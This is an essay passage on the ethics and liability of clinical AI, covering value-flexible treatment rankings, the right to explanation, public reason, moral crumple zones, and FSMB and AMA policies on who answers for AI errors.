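Checking an output for errors may not reveal that it serves the wrong goal. In 2019 the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall discussed Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments. She warned that ranking treatments by survival could impose that priority on patients who care more about something else. She wanted "value-flexible" programs that take account of what each patient values.

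The figures below are invented for a patient who cares more about feeling well than about living as long as possible.

| Treatment | Expected survival (months) | Months too ill for ordinary life | Months well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive chemotherapy | 24 | 10 | 14 |
| Milder chemotherapy | 20 | 3 | 17 |
| Symptom relief only | 12 | 1 | 11 |

The program puts intensive chemotherapy first because it offers the longest survival. Let *w* be the value that the patient places on a month of illness, where a month of feeling well counts as 1. Intensive chemotherapy is then worth 14 + 10w to her, and milder chemotherapy 17 + 3w. She should prefer the intensive treatment only if:

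14 + 10w > 17 + 3w, or w > 3/7 ≈ 0.43

Ranking treatments by survival means setting *w* at 1 for every patient. If this patient would set it at 0.2, the milder treatment is better for her.

Her doctor could check every survival figure against the trials and find no mistake. A faithful explanation might add that good kidney function raised her expected survival with intensive chemotherapy. Neither would reveal the problem with ranking treatments by survival, because that criterion is the same for every patient and is not one of the inputs. She needs to know what the program ranks by, and she needs a doctor who asks what matters to her.

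The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objected that McDougall had not distinguished advice from decisions. A program can report which treatment offers the longest survival and leave the choice to the patient and her doctor. This answers McDougall's worry if both understand the ranking and can see all the options. If the screen shows only the top treatment, they may never discuss a milder one.

Some programs have no stated goal to disclose. For example, a developer might train a program to imitate the choices of past specialists, who may have offered older patients milder treatment without asking them. An explanation of each recommendation might not reveal this pattern. Someone would have to study the program's behaviour, perhaps by changing only the age in many records, and then tell patients the result.

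Liu and Liu use the term "unclaimed decision" for a choice about a system's purpose, threshold, population or priorities that nobody takes responsibility for justifying. For example, a hospital that lowers its sepsis threshold might catch five more cases a month and cause 100 more false alarms. Accuracy tests cannot settle whether that trade-off is worthwhile. Liu and Liu want affected patients and staff to have a say before the hospital makes such choices. They also want someone outside the team that runs the program to be able to trigger a review. Their proposals are untested, but they address this problem more directly than an explanation of one patient's score would.

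### The right to explanation

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argued in 2022 that people have a moral right to explanations from institutions that make important decisions about them. She based this right on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent one's interests and values to decision-makers and to pursue them within an institution. People need to know an institution's rules in order to plan, and they need to know how it applied those rules in order to object to a mistake or an unfair rule. The explanations she had in mind therefore cover the rules behind a decision and what justifies them, but don't need to include every step of a calculation.

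An explanation can help patients plan even when the output is correct. Suppose a program predicts that a patient will have complications after weight-loss surgery, and the hospital puts her low on the waiting list. A surgeon has checked the prediction, and it is sound. If the patient learns that smoking was the main factor, she can stop smoking and ask for a new assessment. A clinician's review of the original prediction could not give her this option, because there was no error to find.

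A counterfactual explanation would work well for a patient waiting for surgery, since it could tell her that stopping smoking would move her up the queue. But the hospital would need to check that stopping also lowers her real risk. Otherwise she could move up the queue without becoming a better candidate for surgery.

This argument gives good support for treating explainability as an independent requirement, but only for some decisions. It applies best when a hospital allocates something scarce, will decide again, and uses factors the patient can change. A patient with a collapsed lung has little use for the program's reasons once her chest tube is in. Even for the patient who smokes, a surgeon who knows the risks might give the same advice, but could not tell her how much smoking had affected her place.

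### Public reason

In 2021, the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure proposed a stricter rule, under which organisations would have a legal duty to be able to explain algorithmic decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities. He drew on public reason, John Rawls's idea that those who exercise political power should justify it with reasons that citizens with different beliefs could accept. Maclure accepted that human minds are opaque too, but argued that courts, appeals and reviews make people give reasons, and that there is no equivalent for opaque AI.

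The legal philosopher Michael Da Silva examines whether this argument requires medical AI to be explainable, and finds two ways to read it. If public reason requires people to know how a program reaches its outputs, the requirement has the familiar problems that it could exclude accurate programs and that explanation methods may mislead. It would also hold AI to a higher standard than drugs and other medical tools. If public reason requires only good reasons for allowing a program into medicine, those reasons can come from trials, device regulators, hospital committees and professional standards, even when the program is opaque.

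Da Silva imagines a program that performs well on varied groups of patients, continues to do so on new data, and leads to better long-term health than the average clinician's advice. If a Shapley analysis then gave a strange account of which inputs mattered, he would investigate further but keep the program in use. He limits his defence mainly to lower-risk systems and wants stricter testing before sale and regular independent audits afterwards.

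His argument depends on institutions doing this work properly, and the public record is not reassuring. Liu and Liu cite an examination of 903 AI devices that the FDA had listed by August 2024. Only 505 had a reported clinical performance study. Of those studies, 41 followed patients forward in time and 12 were randomised. Manufacturers may have done other studies, but citizens cannot assess reasons that have not been made public.

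Better trials would answer that criticism without making any program explainable, but they would not answer Vredenburgh's. Approval of a program justifies using it on patients in general, while the patient on the surgical waiting list wants to know why she is in fortieth place. Da Silva thinks that even rationing decisions do not need strong explainability, whereas Babic and colleagues made an exception for them. The exception seems justified, because a patient who loses a place to someone else is made worse off for that person's benefit.

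### Blame without control

The reasons available to a clinician also affect whether she deserves blame when an output is wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for someone blamed for a failure in an automated system that they had little control over. In Elish's comparison, the person absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

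One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room led the operators to believe it was shut. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although the design of the control room had misled them.

A hospital could put a doctor in the same position by asking her to approve 100 outputs in a morning. If one harms a patient, the record will show her signature. Contracts can have a similar effect. *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer was not held liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

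### Whether a clinician can fairly be liable

US malpractice law generally asks whether a doctor met the standard of care, meaning what a reasonable doctor would have done in the circumstances. In 2019 the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen used this test to work out when a doctor who uses AI would probably be liable for harm:

| Program's advice | Doctor's response | Likely liability if the patient is harmed |
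|---|---|---|
| Standard treatment | Follows it | No |
| Standard treatment | Rejects it | Yes |
| Unusual treatment | Follows it | Yes |
| Unusual treatment | Rejects it and gives standard treatment | No, even if the program was right |

The legally safest course for the doctor is to use AI only to confirm what she would have done anyway. She can work this out without knowing the program's reasons. This incentive is bad for patients whenever the program correctly suggests something unusual. It may weaken if using AI becomes part of the standard of care, since a doctor could then be negligent for ignoring it.

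Whether it is fair to blame a clinician for an error depends on what she could reasonably have done, and the program's reasons are only part of that. A radiologist who confirms a program's mark on a fold of skin can fairly be held liable even if the program is opaque, because she could check the film herself. A nurse who follows a low sepsis score cannot check the forecast itself. It would be fair to ask whether she examined the patient and acted on obvious signs of illness, but unfair to blame her for failing to see that the developer had trained the program badly.

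The same standard should apply when a doctor rejects an output. If she examines the patient and orders a sensible test before overruling an unexplained warning, she has acted responsibly, even if the warning was correct and the patient later becomes ill. Dismissing the warning without checking would be irresponsible.

An explanation helps determine how to divide responsibility for an error, and it can increase a clinician's liability. If the list of factors beside a patient's risk score includes a lactate result that the laboratory has withdrawn, the nurse has had a chance to catch the error and may be more liable for missing it. If the list is unfaithful to the model and leaves out the withdrawn result, more of the blame should move to the company that supplied it.

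### The medical boards' policy

The FSMB holds the doctor "ultimately responsible" for using AI and wants her "held accountable for any harms that occur". This is partly because the boards can discipline doctors but cannot regulate the tools. They would apply more scrutiny as a tool's functions come closer to practising medicine. According to JD Supra, the FSMB represents 71 boards, but its policy is not binding.

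The policy requires a doctor to have a rationale whether she follows the program's advice or departs from it. If she follows it without one, she may fall below the standard of care "no matter how positive the outcome may be". If she departs from it, she should document why, and the reason should generally be that following the advice would not have met the standard of care. Jongsma and Sand also wanted doctors to justify both agreement and disagreement.

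The FSMB would not ban black-box programs. It accepts that a doctor may be unable to explain each step, but still expects "a reasonable interpretation of how the AI arrived at a particular output". That expectation is the weakest part of the policy. A doctor who cannot find out how a program works can only guess, and a plausible guess may be wrong. The boards would do better to ask only for the doctor's medical reasons and what she knows about the program's performance.

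Ashoo thinks the rule on accountability made sense in 2024, but he questions it because doctors missed many AI errors in later experiments. He concludes that safety policies should not assume doctors will verify AI advice, not that doctors can never do so. The FSMB asks hospitals to give doctors training and performance reports, and wants tools that boards can audit, but it holds doctors accountable whether or not anyone has met these requests.

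### The American Medical Association's framework

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, released a framework on 29 October 2026 that divides responsibility differently (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). It gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The AMA believes doctors should not be the last barrier protecting patients from AI errors when developers and hospitals control much of how the tools are built and used, a concern very close to Elish's.

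*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) notes that the framework also targets indemnification clauses. Under such a clause, a customer agrees to cover the vendor's losses if someone sues, so a hospital or practice could end up paying for a defect that only the vendor could have fixed.

In November the AMA went further and called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim and Owens report that the AMA also wants developers to carry adequate insurance and disclose performance data. It wants organisations that require the use of a product to be responsible for harmful errors. An earlier AMA policy, described by Nashville Medical News, placed liability on whoever was best able to know a system's risks and prevent harm.

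That principle is sound, but it doesn't justify protecting physicians in every case. The radiologist looking at the film is well placed to prevent harm from a misplaced mark, and she has less reason to look carefully if she can never be liable. The AMA also has an interest in reducing its members' liability. The protection would depend heavily on how "as intended" is interpreted. If a developer instructs doctors to verify every output, a doctor who misses an error may not have used the product as intended and could lose her protection.

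In one of the AMA's examples, a program gives plausible advice based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may be unable to check it. A list of the program's inputs could help her. Hearing Review reports that a separate AMA policy requires clinical AI to provide understandable explanations and does not let companies' intellectual property override patients' right to transparency. The two policies are in tension, because a physician who receives a useful explanation has a weaker claim that she could not have prevented the harm.

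Moving liability to developers could leave patients worse off if they cannot prove their case. Cohen, quoted by Medical Brief, says patients may struggle to get information about a product's inner workings, propose a reasonable alternative design, or show that the AI caused the harm. The companies and clinicians involved may also blame one another. A faithful account of what determined the AI's output would be useful evidence, even long after it was too late to overrule that output. Explainability would serve accountability rather than oversight in such cases, though logs and repeated tests of the program might provide much of the same evidence.

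### The case for keeping clinicians accountable

*The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) describes a 2026 commentary in Annals of Internal Medicine in which the physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman argue that clinicians should remain accountable for treatment decisions no matter how accurate AI becomes. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks, but say that choosing treatment has no single correct answer. Patients often differ from those in trials or have different goals, so departing from the technically correct option can be good medicine, and someone has to answer for that choice.

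Parsons and Rodman think a clinician who will answer for the result weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". When she expects to see the patient again, she also considers which choices would preserve their relationship if things went badly. They add that her accountability is real only if she still reasons about the decision and has a stake in its outcome, a condition that a doctor who signs 100 outputs in a morning would not meet.

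The condition also leads to the most serious objection to their view. Suppose AI becomes better than doctors at choosing treatments, even judged by patients' own goals. A doctor who always follows its advice is no longer reasoning about the decision, so her accountability is empty. If she reasons independently and overrules it, her patients will do worse on average. Having a stake may make her decisions worse, because fear of a lawsuit can lead doctors to order unnecessary tests or avoid reasonable risks. And if patients mainly need someone to answer for harm, a hospital or developer could compensate them and correct the fault without a doctor making each decision.

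Parsons and Rodman can reply that patients do not arrive with complete goals for a program to apply. The woman choosing between two kinds of chemotherapy may not know how she feels about ten months of illness until she has talked it through with someone. A doctor can help her decide, and take responsibility for that help, without predicting survival better than the program does. This argument is convincing for her choice, but much less so for a decision such as whether to give antibiotics within the hour, where nearly all patients want the same thing and accuracy matters most.

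Even in the chemotherapy case, the doctor and patient depend on the program's figures. If the program overestimates survival with the intensive treatment by a year, they could weigh the options carefully and still make a choice the patient would regret. The doctor should answer for how she advised the patient and for any error in the figures that she could reasonably have noticed, and the developer should answer for any other errors in them.
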